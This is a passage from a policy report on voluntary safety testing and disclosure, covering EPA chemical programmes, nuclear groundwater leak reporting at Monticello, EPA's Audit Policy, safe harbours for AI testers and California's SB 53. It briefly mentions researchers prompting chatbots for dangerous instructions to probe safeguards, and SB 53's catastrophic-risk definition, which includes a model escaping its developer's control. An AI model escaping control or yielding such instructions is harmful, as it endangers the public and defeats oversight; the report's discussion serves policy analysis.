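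EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Voluntary Chemical Evaluation Program Did Not Achieve Children's Health Protection Goals* (2011) traced what happened to the 23 chemicals over the next ten years:

| Outcome | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| **No company sponsored the chemical** | 3 |
| **Sponsors never supplied first-tier information** | 5 |
| **EPA never decided whether it needed more data** | 2 |
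| **Sponsors did not provide the further studies EPA requested** | 7 |
| **EPA needed no more data** | 6 |

Some of these losses had innocent explanations. According to EPA, one of the three chemicals without a sponsor was a pesticide, which the law did not cover, and companies no longer produced the other two. The five sponsors that supplied no information dropped out after EPA stopped paying for the expert reviews, which they would then have had to pay for themselves.

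The seven chemicals for which sponsors did not provide further studies were benzene, toluene, two forms of xylene and three flame retardants. The makers of two of the flame retardants were already ending production. EPA tried to negotiate a binding agreement to test the third, but its maker agreed to withdraw it from the market instead. EPA did not get the test results, but the withdrawal was likely to reduce future exposure.

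EPA also took almost three years to decide whether it needed more data on one of the flame retardants. The sponsors of benzene and toluene took more than four years to submit their first reports. EPA had suggested how long individual tests should take, but set no deadlines for submitting reports or reviewing them.

By 2011, EPA had not assessed the risk to children from any of the 23 chemicals, even the six with enough data. It posted the sponsors' reports and the experts' comments online but did nothing to explain them to parents, who after a decade still could not find out from EPA whether any of the chemicals was safe.

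The Inspector General concluded that the pilot had failed and that EPA had not shown it could protect children's health through a voluntary programme. The Inspector General blamed the pilot's design and EPA's decision not to use its legal powers when sponsors dropped out. EPA agreed that a voluntary programme with "no strongly integrated regulatory component" was not a successful model. Because EPA's choices contributed so much to the failure, the pilot is weak evidence that a better-run voluntary programme would also have failed.

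### Why the two programmes performed differently

| | High Production Volume Challenge | Children's programme |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | Chemicals above a fixed production volume | 23 chemicals already detected in people, food, water or air |
| **Commitment** | One promise to supply a full set of basic data | A new decision at each of three tiers |
| **Publication** | Test plans open to public comment, data in a public database | Reports and expert comments posted online, with no explanation for parents |
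| **Regulatory backstop** | Test rules for 16 of 265 unsponsored chemicals by July 2007 | No test rules by 2011 |

A volume threshold is easy to apply and leaves little room to choose convenient chemicals, though it misses hazardous ones that companies make in small amounts. For the children's programme, EPA chose chemicals that already had plenty of data, expecting them to move quickly through the tiers. It left out phthalates, which were common in toys, because other agencies were studying them, and bisphenol A, which was used in baby bottles, because it was not in the monitoring data that EPA used. EPA replied to the Inspector General that no data available in 2000 could identify the chemicals that affected children most.

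In the children's programme, a company could take credit for volunteering, complete the first tier and then decline EPA's request for more detailed studies, which were the most likely to settle whether its product was harmful. In the Challenge, a company made one promise covering all the basic data, which may have helped more chemicals complete the programme. But the children's programme also asked for more difficult work, so the comparison does not show how much the tiers affected completion.

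Neither programme was backed by a credible threat of regulation. EPA had turned to volunteers because test rules were hard to write, which also meant it could not convincingly threaten to impose them on companies that refused. Most companies joined the Challenge anyway, perhaps because EPA publicly named and praised sponsors. The lack of a credible threat probably mattered more after they joined, because EPA had no quick way to penalise a sponsor that missed its deadline or submitted poor data.

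### EPA's power to order tests since 2016

Congress amended the U.S. Code in 2016 to strengthen EPA's testing powers. If a chemical may present an unreasonable risk, EPA can now require tests by issuing an order, which is usually faster than writing a rule. It can also order tests it needs to complete a risk evaluation or review a new chemical, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. This largely resolves the earlier problem that EPA needed evidence of risk before it could require the tests that would provide that evidence.

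EPA must still write a rule to require testing if its only grounds are high production and exposure. It can also require data to help it decide which chemicals to evaluate first, but it may not use that power to set a minimum data requirement for chemicals in general. EPA therefore cannot use that power to make the Challenge's basic data set compulsory for every high-volume chemical.

EPA must also explain why it needs each test. In March 2022, it ordered seven companies to test 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used in chemical production, on earthworms and quail. Their trade group challenged the quail test. In *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Henderson, 2024), a federal appeals court held that EPA had to support a test order with substantial evidence from its public record. EPA had relied partly on documents it did not release until the trade group sued, so the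 court set the order aside and sent it back to EPA.

EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* names 15 chemicals for which the agency has issued orders since 2016. Two of them, p-dichlorobenzene and 1,2-dichloroethane, were in the children's programme, but their sponsors never supplied first-tier information. The new orders required data on workers' exposure and harm to invertebrates such as earthworms, so they did not fill the gap in EPA's information about children.

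National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported in June that EPA had issued no test orders since October 2024. EPA was not expected to issue any until companies had submitted the existing studies due in 2027 on the next group of chemicals. Its authority to charge companies fees towards its chemical reviews was also due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended it.

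## The nuclear industry's voluntary rules for reporting groundwater leaks

In 2006, American nuclear power companies voluntarily agreed to look for radioactive leaks beneath their own plants and to tell officials about any leak above a fixed size, even if federal rules did not require them to. Unlike EPA's children's chemical programme, the scheme set deadlines for reports, the shortest of which is the end of the next business day.

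### The tritium leaks

Most of the leaks involved tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that reactors produce as a by-product. Its radiation cannot penetrate skin, so it mainly threatens people who drink a lot of contaminated water. In May 2006, ENN's *Nuclear Industry Adopts New Detection, Disclosure Policy on Radioactive Water* reported that tritium had reached groundwater at about six plants over ten years. Some leaks had gone unnoticed for as long as 12 years.

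Only the leak at Braidwood, an Illinois plant owned by Exelon, had spread beyond the plant boundary. About 6 million gallons (23 million litres) of water had escaped, and Illinois sued Exelon for breaking state environmental laws.

The radiation doses were small. *Senior Management Review of Overall Regulatory Approach to Groundwater Protection* (Borchardt, 2011) gives the example of a household well with 1,600 picocuries of tritium per litre, about the level in one well near Braidwood. EPA's limit for public drinking water is 20,000. Someone who drank from the well for a year would receive about 0.3 millirem, a thousandth of the yearly dose from natural sources. The World Health Organization's guideline is more than 13 times EPA's limit, while most European Union countries use a screening value about a seventh of EPA's limit.

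Plant operators already had to report their releases to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) every year, and to write to NRC within 30 days if samples from outside the plant exceeded set levels. But they did not generally have to announce a leak that stayed on site. The indicator NRC used to grade how well a plant controls radioactive releases also did not change after the Braidwood leak, according to the agency's *Groundwater Task Force Final Report* (2010).

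Barack Obama, then a senator from Illinois, welcomed the industry's plan but said that telling officials and the public "shouldn't just be a courtesy. It should be the law." David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, praised the promise to look harder for leaks, pointing out that a company that does not look for problems has nothing to report.

### What the 2007 guidance requires

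The companies' chief nuclear officers voted unanimously for the scheme, and their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, published the final version as *Industry Ground Water Protection Initiative* (2007), also known as NEI 07-07. The association described participation as a binding commitment, although no law required it.

| Step | Reporting trigger | Recipient and deadline | What federal rules already required |
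|---|---|---|---|
| **Call about a leak** | More than 100 gallons (380 litres) of radioactive liquid that could reach groundwater | State and local officials, by the end of the next business day | No call if the leak stayed on site |
| **Call about a water sample** | A result above the plant's reporting level, off site or in drinkable water on site | State and local officials, by the end of the next business day | A written report to NRC for off-site samples |
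| **Written report** | A result above that level in on-site groundwater that people drink or could drink | NRC within 30 days, with copies to state and local officials | The same report, but only for off-site samples |
| **Annual publication** | Every on-site groundwater sample, and every leak that led to a call | NRC, which puts the reports online | Annual reports on releases and on the plant's surroundings |
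| **Self-assessment and peer review** | Every five years after the first round | The company and reviewers working for the trade association | Nothing |

The main trigger for reporting is the leak's volume, whereas NRC's limits depend on the dose people might receive. An operator can therefore apply the trigger before anyone knows whether the leak is dangerous. If the operator cannot measure the volume, it must call if the leak probably exceeds 100 gallons. It can also report smaller leaks if it thinks they warrant a call. It need not report a spill onto pavement or another fairly watertight surface if it cleans up the liquid before the end of the next business day.

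The caller should give the time and source of the leak, the contaminants and their concentrations, whether the leak has stopped, an estimate of the public's dose if one is available, and a time when more information will follow. The operator does not have to wait for all of these facts before calling, because the guidance lists several of them only "if known".

An interim version, *Industry Ground Water Protection Voluntary Communication Protocol* (2006), was stricter in some ways. Operators had to report leaks of any size from higher-risk equipment such as spent-fuel pools, and any leak they could not measure. But the 2006 version covered only groundwater that people drank or could drink, a restriction the 2007 version dropped for leaks.

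The guidance is stricter about reporting than about testing. Operators must study how groundwater flows beneath the site and set up a monitoring programme, but they only have to "consider" where to place wells. According to a list of answers to common questions, joining the scheme does not commit a company to drilling more wells. Lochbaum's objection therefore still applied to a company that placed its wells badly.

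The voluntary rules do not include residents among those operators should notify of a leak. They say operators should ask officials how they will use or distribute the information, so officials decide whether the public hears about a leak before the annual report.

### How well operators followed it

The NRC inspected all 65 plant sites between August 2008 and August 2010. Inspectors divided the guidance into 42 elements and checked each site for them. Conatser (2011), in *Summary of Results from Completion of NRC's Temporary Instruction TI 2515/173*, reports that 37 sites had all 42. Across the industry, 183 of 2,730 elements (about 7%) were missing.

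Those figures probably overstate how much the industry had completed. Inspectors checked that a site had, for example, a groundwater study, but not that its findings were correct. When an inspection report lacked enough detail to judge an element, the NRC counted the element as complete. Most sites had arrangements for written and annual reports. The most common gaps were in plans for cleaning up leaks, assessments of where leaks might occur, peer reviews, and briefings for state and local officials.

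The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, reached a more favourable conclusion from its own peer reviews. Its *Industry Ground Water Protection Initiative (NEI 07-07) Lessons Learned* calls the scheme a success and attributes most gaps to incomplete paperwork. It reports that by then every plant had some way to detect leaks early, usually because it had drilled more wells, which the guidance did not require. It also acknowledges that the peer reviews ran late and that the people companies contacted about leaks "varied widely".

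NRC found many of the same weaknesses as the industry's own review, which the industry had an interest in passing. NRC's *Follow-up on the Industry's Ground Water Protection Initiative* (2011) listed 13 sites with five or more missing elements, and NRC told inspectors to recheck them by the end of 2012.

NRC's task force suggested in 2010 that the agency consider making the scheme compulsory. Senior managers declined. Borchardt explains that they did not expect a rule to increase public safety substantially, which is the legal test for requiring changes at existing plants. NRC also generally lacks the authority to regulate solely to protect the environment. Many of the people and groups it consulted objected to its reliance on a voluntary scheme.

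In an August 2011 letter, the NRC said its inspections would help it decide whether to expand the monitoring requirements (NRC, 2011). In May 2012, the commissioners voted to continue the existing approach, including a new rule on planning for the clean-up of closed plants (Vietti-Cook, 2012, *Staff Requirements*). Chairman Gregory Jaczko voted with them but called accidental releases "simply not acceptable" (Jaczko, 2012, *Notation Vote Response Sheet*).

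### Whether a call to the state requires a federal report

A separate federal rule requires an operator to report to NRC, within four hours, any event related to public health or the environment about which it notifies another government agency. Companies therefore had to work out whether a voluntary call to state officials meant they also had to file a federal report. NRC posts such reports on its website, so the answer could determine whether the public had any way to learn of a leak before the annual report.

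To avoid the duty to file a federal report, the 2006 interim protocol called the conversation "informal" and stated that it was not a "notification" under the federal rule. The industry asked the NRC to clarify. The 2007 guidance says only that a call "may also require" a federal report.

Companies still disagreed four years later. In emails about the Hatch plant in Georgia, NRC employees Morris and Nielsen (2011) discussed its operator, Southern Company, which had historically refused to file these reports. Nielsen conceded that Southern technically did not have to file one after an informal call under a voluntary scheme, as long as it expected no public interest. But he had still pressed the company to file, pointing out that every other operator in the region did so and that it helped public confidence.

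The NRC later described the duty more firmly. Its page about a leak in Minnesota, *Tritium and Effluent Release Issue*, states without qualification that operators must tell the NRC whenever they notify another government agency.

### The Monticello leak

The Minnesota leak occurred at Xcel Energy's Monticello plant, which is on the Mississippi River about 35 miles upstream of Minneapolis. On 22 November 2022, a routine sample from a well between the reactor and turbine buildings showed high levels of tritium. Xcel told the state and the NRC the same day, a day earlier than the industry guidance required.

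The NRC posted the notice on its website on 23 November. The notice listed the event as a non-emergency and its source as still under investigation. It did not include the amount of water leaked, which Xcel did not yet know. By 21 December, Xcel had traced the leak to a pipe in a narrow gap between the buildings and built a temporary system to catch the water.

Xcel and the state made no wider announcement until 16 March 2023, 114 days after the discovery. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Minnesota state agencies monitoring cleanup of tritium leak* (2023) put the leak at about 400,000 gallons (1.5 million litres). That was 4,000 times the volume that triggers a call under the guidance, yet NRC said the leak had not met any of its own reporting criteria. Xcel had to report the leak to federal regulators only because it had told the state.

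The guidance's later steps would not have informed residents much sooner. A 30-day report goes to officials and is due only if the contaminated groundwater is or could become drinking water. The well results were due to appear in Xcel Energy's *2022 Annual Radioactive Effluent Release Report*, which is dated 10 May 2023. If Xcel and the state had done no more than follow the guidance, the NRC's short web notice would have been the main public record for more than five months.

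Even some local officials did not learn of the leak promptly. Monticello's mayor told a local newspaper that the city learned the extent of the leak at the end of February, according to The Patriot's *Response to Monticello nuclear facility water leak*. The neighbouring city of Becker learned of the leak from the news, though it had little practical need for a warning because its nearest well was more than three and a half miles upstream. The guidance does not specify which "designated State/Local officials" a company must choose.

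### Why nobody told residents

In Bloomberg's *Nuclear Plant Near Minneapolis Reports Leak of Tainted Water* (2023), Xcel's spokesman attributed the delay to the lack of an immediate safety risk, saying the company had concentrated on investigating and containing the leak. Chris Clark, who ran Xcel's business in Minnesota, told The Patriot that the company published more when the state and the city asked it to.

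A state Pollution Control Agency spokesman said officials had delayed telling the public so they could first learn where the leak was, how much had escaped and where the water was moving (Phillis and Biraben, 2023, *Nuclear power plant 35 miles outside Minneapolis leaked radioactive waste*). He added that the plant was responsible for disclosing the leak, and that the state would have told residents immediately if they had been in imminent danger. The NRC said its notice had been public since November.

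Waiting for better information explains why nobody announced a volume in November, but residents could still have received a brief notice then. The NRC posted one before anyone had found the source, and the guidance assumes that early reports will be incomplete.

Shelby Burma, who lived minutes from the plant, said the delay made the assurances of safety hard to believe. Larry Jacobs, a professor at the University of Minnesota, said withholding the news looked like a strategy to avoid embarrassment. He argued that residents had a right to bring in outside experts and reach their own conclusions.

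The evidence supports the officials' assessment of the danger. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the industry, agreed that people had no reason to worry if the water stayed on site. NRC said there were no drinking-water wells between the leak and the river. The leaked water was heavily contaminated, however. By December 2023, Xcel had raised its estimate of the tritium released from 8 to 14 curies, and *Monticello Plant Entering Final Phase of Groundwater Recovery* (Chapman, 2023) gave the volume as 750,000 to 900,000 gallons. Those figures imply an average of 4 to 5 million picocuries per litre, more than 200 times EPA's drinking-water limit. Residents were safe because nobody was drinking the water, and they had to rely on Xcel and the regulators to know that.

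### The second leak and later notices

On 22 March 2023, six days after the announcement, monitoring showed that the temporary system was no longer catching all the water. Fortune's *Hundreds of gallons of radioactive water has once again leaked* (2023) reports that Xcel announced the new leak the next day, although it was probably less than a hundredth the size of the first. The company then shut down the reactor to replace the pipe. According to NRC's *Controlled Shutdown of Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant Due to Increased Tritium Levels* (2023), the plant's licence did not require the shutdown.

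Later that year, Xcel said that contaminated groundwater might have reached the area near the Mississippi, according to FOX 9's *Xcel Energy*. As of December, nobody had found tritium in the river. That month, the state fined Xcel for storing contaminated groundwater in tanks before it obtained a permit, not for its silence (Minnesota Pollution Control Agency, *Xcel Energy Inc. fined $14,000 related to tritiated water storage*, 2023).

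Xcel had promised to review how it shared information, and its public notices became faster. On 16 January 2025, about 450 gallons of recovered groundwater spilled from a hose inside the plant's fence. City of Monticello's *Xcel Energy Community Notification* (2025) published the company's account the next day. By then Xcel had pumped out more than 8 million gallons, and tritium concentrations in the groundwater had fallen by over 90%.

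The NRC made no comparable promise. Its page about the leak, last updated in December 2023, includes a question about changing the agency's criteria for public reporting. The agency answers that it continually reviews its rules and changes them when appropriate.

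## Laws that protect, reward or forbid voluntary testing

A company that looks for its own hazards may find that it has been breaking the law. It must then weigh the consequences of admitting the violation against the chance that nobody else will find it. Since the 1990s, EPA has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations, and many American states have kept companies' audit reports out of court. Researchers now want similar protection for people who test AI models. Governments can also forbid a test, as the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) did in 2004 when a beef producer asked to check all its cattle for mad cow disease.

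### EPA's discount for confessing

EPA's civil fines usually have two parts. One reflects the gravity of the violation, and the other takes back whatever the company gained by breaking the law. Under the Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, EPA waives the whole gravity part if a company meets nine conditions:

1. It found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
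2. It did not find it through monitoring, sampling or auditing that the law required.
3. It told EPA in writing within 21 days, or sooner if another law says so.
4. It did so before a regulator was likely to learn of the violation some other way.
5. It corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days of discovery.
6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. It had not had the same or a closely related violation at that site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the past five.
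8. The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an existing order or settlement.
9. It cooperated with EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first still gets a 75% reduction in the penalty. EPA won't recommend prosecuting a company that discloses a crime and meets the relevant conditions, and it does not routinely ask for audit reports. The 21-day period for disclosure starts when any employee has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred, so a company cannot extend the deadline by delaying a confirmatory test.

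The second condition limits the discount on fines to voluntary testing. The eighth withholds it in the cases that matter most to people nearby. None of the nine conditions requires the company to tell its workers or neighbours anything. The policy also does not help a company that tests for an unregulated hazard, because that company has no fine to reduce.

The discount is most attractive when the violation saved the company no money. Suppose the gravity part of a fine would be $100,000. If the company failed to file a form, disclosure costs it almost nothing. If it saved $200,000 by not installing a filter, EPA can still collect that $200,000 after a disclosure. A company that stays silent risks the full $300,000, so silence is cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught exceeds two thirds. A company that discloses must also pay for the filter promptly.

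### What companies confessed to

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed in 137 cases under EPA's Audit Policy with violations that EPA found through ordinary enforcement between 1994 and 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations but 17% of the others, and companies rarely disclosed illegal emissions.

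In 1998, an EPA newsletter highlighted 600 disclosed violations at 314 facilities. Of these, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The other 89 were failures to have plans for preventing diesel spills.

The percentages need some care because three large cases supplied 1,493 of the 3,400 violations. A missing report can also be more dangerous than a small leak, since local authorities may need it to prepare for a spill. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore compared the fines EPA proposed before any discount, which also suggested that the self-disclosed violations were less serious. The data cannot show whether companies hid worse violations, fixed them quietly, or had none.

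*Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008) found that recent enforcement made facilities more likely to disclose violations. Other researchers found no such effect, but did find that large companies used the policy more than small ones.

Evidence on whether companies improve afterwards is also mixed. Among 178 chemical industry facilities, those that used the policy had much the same emissions trends afterwards as those that did not, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of reductions. Legal scholar Jodi Short found that companies that commit to policing themselves comply better under certain conditions, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*. Both findings can be true, because a company can improve its compliance by filing its reports on time without reducing its emissions.

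EPA's Audit Policy is still in use. About 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, according to Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) counts 538 disclosures and audit agreements with new owners in the 2025 fiscal year, covering 957 facilities.

In December 2025, EPA's acting head of enforcement told staff to promote self-reporting and voluntary audits, but generally not to use settlements to impose monitoring or reporting beyond what regulations require (Pritzlaff, 2025, *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*). Staff now also need approval from the head of enforcement before they start negotiating for a third-party audit.

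A discount on a fine is worth little to a company that does not expect to be fined. In the example above, had the missing filter saved only $20,000, the company would gain by disclosing if it put its chance of getting caught above one in six. Sources disagree about whether that chance has changed recently. EPA reports that it concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* reports a historic low in civil cases concluded in court between late January and November 2025. Both counts can be correct because EPA handles many cases administratively, without going to court. The Union of Concerned Scientists acknowledges that EPA concluded more administrative cases, but found that the penalties were much lighter.

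### Keeping audit reports out of court

Many companies wanted more than reduced fines. Before the Audit Policy, several had discovered that practices they thought harmless were producing illegal emissions. They reported the emissions to regulators, who fined them heavily. The best-known case involved the brewer Coors in Colorado.

Several states responded by creating an audit privilege, which prevents opponents in a lawsuit from demanding a company's self-audit documents or using them as evidence. Oregon passed the first such law in 1993. By August 2001, 25 states had a privilege, according to an EPA list cited by Pfaff and Sanchirico. Twenty of them also offered some immunity from penalties, as did Rhode Island, which had no privilege.

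One reason for a privilege is that companies can usually test their own plants more cheaply and thoroughly than a regulator can. To check its Texas facilities for leaks, Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 locations, which produced 4 to 7 million data points. Any of that data might later help someone sue the company, and employees might leak it or have to testify about it. A privilege reduces what Wagner called the penalty for knowledge, which should lead companies to test more. If they then repair what they find, the neighbours are safer even if they never see the report.

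One objection to a privilege is that it also hides results from the people who were harmed, who may need them to prove their case or protect themselves. For example, a privilege broad enough to cover DuPont's PFOA tests could have kept the results from the lawyer who sent them to EPA. DuPont ran those tests without a privilege to encourage it.

EPA called the broader state laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take back regulatory authority from states that adopted them. Legal scholar David Dana argued in 1996 that privileges would weaken companies' incentive to prevent and fix violations. In 1997, Eric Orts and Paula Murray proposed a compromise that would give a privilege only to companies that audit themselves under a disclosure system supervised by EPA. A regulator would then know about the hazard, but an injured neighbour still could not use the report in court.

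It is hard to tell how many extra tests a privilege produces, because the audits it protects are confidential. The Audit Policy requires disclosure to a regulator in exchange for its reward, whereas a privilege alone guarantees only confidentiality.

Mondaq's *Environmental Self-Audits* explains that state audit privileges apply only to violations of that state's own laws and regulations and typically give no immunity from federal enforcement. Companies can add protection by having lawyers direct the audit, which may bring it under attorney-client privilege. Some industry lawyers also want a federal audit privilege. Mondaq's *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook* argues that EPA's 2025 guidance does little without one, or without changes to the agency's penalty policies.

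### How fear of lawsuits buries findings

Cyber insurance covers losses from events such as hacking and data theft, and a serious attack usually leads to a forensic investigation of how the intruder got in. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers as a way to limit liability. The companies then have lawyers manage the investigation and bury its findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, even though other companies could use them to prevent similar attacks.

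Trout and colleagues see no reason to think AI will be different. The comparison is closest for investigations that follow an AI accident, when a lawsuit is already likely. When a developer evaluates a model before release, the model has not yet injured anyone who could sue, and the developer needs the results to decide whether to release it, so it may be less inclined to suppress them. But the same results could later be used to show that the developer knew of a danger, a problem that manufacturers of toxic products also face.

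Trout and colleagues recommend disclosure mandates, clearer rules on liability, and changes to the rules on what companies must hand over in court. They also suggest a government database to which companies could report AI incidents anonymously, modelled on one that NASA runs for aviation. Several of them work for insurers, which would benefit from more data on accidents. They do not propose general immunity, and they warn against granting immunity merely for obtaining a safety certificate.

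### Safe harbours for people who test AI

The Audit Policy and audit privileges protect organisations that test themselves, while the safe harbours proposed for AI mainly protect outsiders who test someone else's model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups that need protection.

Independent researchers often have to make a model misbehave to test it. For example, a researcher might ask a chatbot for dangerous instructions to see whether its safeguards work. Developers' terms of service and enforcement methods are meant to deter misuse, but they can also affect honest researchers, who fear losing their accounts or facing legal action.

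Professional auditors face a different risk, which is that a developer might sue them over an honest but critical report that damaged its sales or share price. Auditors usually have far less money than the companies they examine, so they may turn down work on the most dangerous systems, which most need an independent check.

Under the proposal, a safe harbour would protect both groups from lawsuits over authorised testing and from losing access to the model. They would have to:

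- test in good faith and under published rules;
- disclose what they find responsibly;
- not take or misuse sensitive information; and
- not do anything that would break other laws.

In a dispute, the tester would have to show that they had met these conditions. EPA decides in a similar way whether a company has earned its discount, but its policy is only guidance, while a safe harbour written into law would bind the courts.

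Brundage and colleagues worry that a carelessly drafted safe harbour could leave a liability gap, in which someone harmed by a model has nobody to sue. This could happen if an auditor approved safeguards that later failed, and the law shielded the auditor for acting in good faith and the developer for passing the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want narrow protection for testers, and they warn that broadly shielding developers in return for shallow audits would make almost everyone worse off.

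Developers could offer much of this protection without legislation by publishing explicit permission to test, providing a channel for reporting problems and promising not to retaliate against people who find them. Published policies on reporting security flaws are already common in cybersecurity, but Brundage and colleagues write that AI still needs similar norms for a wider range of harms. When developers do give outside testers access to non-public information, they typically negotiate individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, so researchers without such a contract have little way to know what protection others have obtained.

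### The beef producer that could not test

In December 2003, inspectors found bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in a cow in Washington State. BSE destroys the brain and always kills the animal. Scientists believe people can catch a fatal human form by eating contaminated beef, and about 190 people had died of it by 2006, nearly all in the United Kingdom. After the discovery, Japan, South Korea and Mexico, three of the four largest importers of American beef, banned it.

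Creekstone Farms, a Kansas company that slaughtered about 300,000 Black Angus cattle a year, said the lost exports were costing it $200,000 a day. Japan had accounted for 20% of its sales and insisted that the United States test every animal. Creekstone decided to test every animal itself, using a rapid test that gave results in about eight hours, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Creekstone Farms Premium Beef, L.L.C. v. Department of Agriculture* (2008).

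The manufacturer, Bio-Rad, would not sell Creekstone the kits without USDA's permission, which Creekstone requested in February 2004. In March, USDA restricted the sale and use of all BSE tests to laboratories it had approved, and in April it refused Creekstone's request. *The Private Testing of Mad Cow Disease* (Viña, 2004), a report for Congress, gives USDA's reasons. USDA had licensed the kits only for monitoring the disease in the national herd, and it said Creekstone's plan "implied a consumer safety aspect that is not scientifically warranted". Creekstone then asked to work as a satellite of Kansas State University's approved laboratory, but USDA refused again, calling BSE testing "an inherently governmental function".

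#### The false-assurance argument

USDA had serious scientific grounds for concern, because customers might take "tested for BSE" to mean "free of BSE" and the test could not support that. The rapid test detects BSE only in the last two or three months before symptoms appear, and symptoms take two to eight years to develop, with an average of five. A calf infected at birth with a typical five-year incubation would not test positive until it was almost five years old. Most American cattle are slaughtered before they are two, so a test at slaughter would catch only the fastest-developing cases.

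The same test is useful for monitoring because officials can use it on animals that are already sick or cannot stand. In the 26 months from June 2004, USDA tested more than 750,000 cattle, concentrating on these high-risk animals. It found two more cases, then cut testing to about 40,000 animals a year.

But the false-assurance argument does not obviously justify a ban. Creekstone could have told buyers that a negative result in a young animal does not rule out infection, and USDA could have objected to any label that implied otherwise. USDA also wrote that private testing conflicted with its duty to "maintain domestic and international confidence in U.S. cattle and beef products". This is a weaker reason to forbid a test, because an accurate positive result would damage confidence too.

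Larger meatpackers also opposed the plan. McEowen, in *USDA Can Block "Mad Cow" Testing*, reports that they publicly said the test would give false assurance about safety, but privately complained to USDA that it would give Creekstone a marketing advantage. They may have feared unravelling, in which one producer advertises tested beef and its competitors then have to pay for tests or risk losing sales. Their private complaint suggests that they expected customers to value the test, though it does not make the scientific objection wrong.

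#### The ruling and the claim it left open

Creekstone sued in 2006. USDA relied on a 1913 law that Congress passed after dealers sold farmers worthless serum against hog cholera. The law covers products used in "the treatment of domestic animals". The trial court accepted most of USDA's arguments but ruled in 2007 that a BSE test could not be treatment, because the disease has no cure and the test works only on dead animals.

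In August 2008, the appeals court reversed that ruling by two votes to one. USDA's regulations defined treatment to include diagnosis and prevention, and the majority found this definition reasonable. A positive test identifies the disease and helps officials trace and contain it, even though it cannot save the cow. Judge Judith Rogers agreed with the result on the narrower ground that USDA could restrict permits to import the kits, which Bio-Rad made in France.

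Chief Judge David Sentelle dissented because he thought USDA had interpreted the law unreasonably broadly, and that a kit used only to diagnose an incurable disease was not a form of treatment. He also questioned the fear of false assurance. As he read the record, Creekstone wanted only to assure foreign buyers that its beef was as well tested as beef from their own countries.

Creekstone had also claimed that USDA's refusal was arbitrary, and therefore unlawful even if USDA had the power to regulate the kits. Neither side had asked the trial court for an early ruling on that claim, so the appeals court did not consider it and sent the case back. The appeals court therefore decided in 2008 that USDA could forbid private BSE testing, but did not decide whether USDA had good enough reasons to forbid Creekstone's.

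## What the law requires AI developers to test and report, and what they test by choice

AI developers may run almost any test they like on their own models, whereas USDA could stop a beef producer from testing its own cattle. American law also leaves AI developers largely free not to test. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that require the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report on how they carry it out. None of these laws specifies a test that a developer must run. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, but leaves much of the choice of tests to the developers.

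### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

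The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

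A large frontier developer has four main duties:

- **Framework.** It must publish a plan describing how it approaches ten subjects, including how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside testers and how it protects its models from theft. It must follow the plan, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.
- **Transparency report.** By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.
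- **Summaries of internal use.** Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.
- **Incident reports.** It must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

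Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but their transparency reports need only basic facts such as a model's languages and intended uses. The law sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers and none for smaller ones. Only the state's Attorney General can seek these fines, and members of the public cannot sue a developer for breaking the reporting rules. Employees can sue a developer that punishes them for raising a safety concern.

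California's legislators noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient. SB 53 made publishing a framework compulsory without specifying what it should promise. Developers must describe how they assess dangerous capabilities, which in practice means they must do some testing, but the law leaves the method to them. A developer could measure a model's knowledge of biological weapons with a written quiz, a laboratory trial or the judgement of a few experts.

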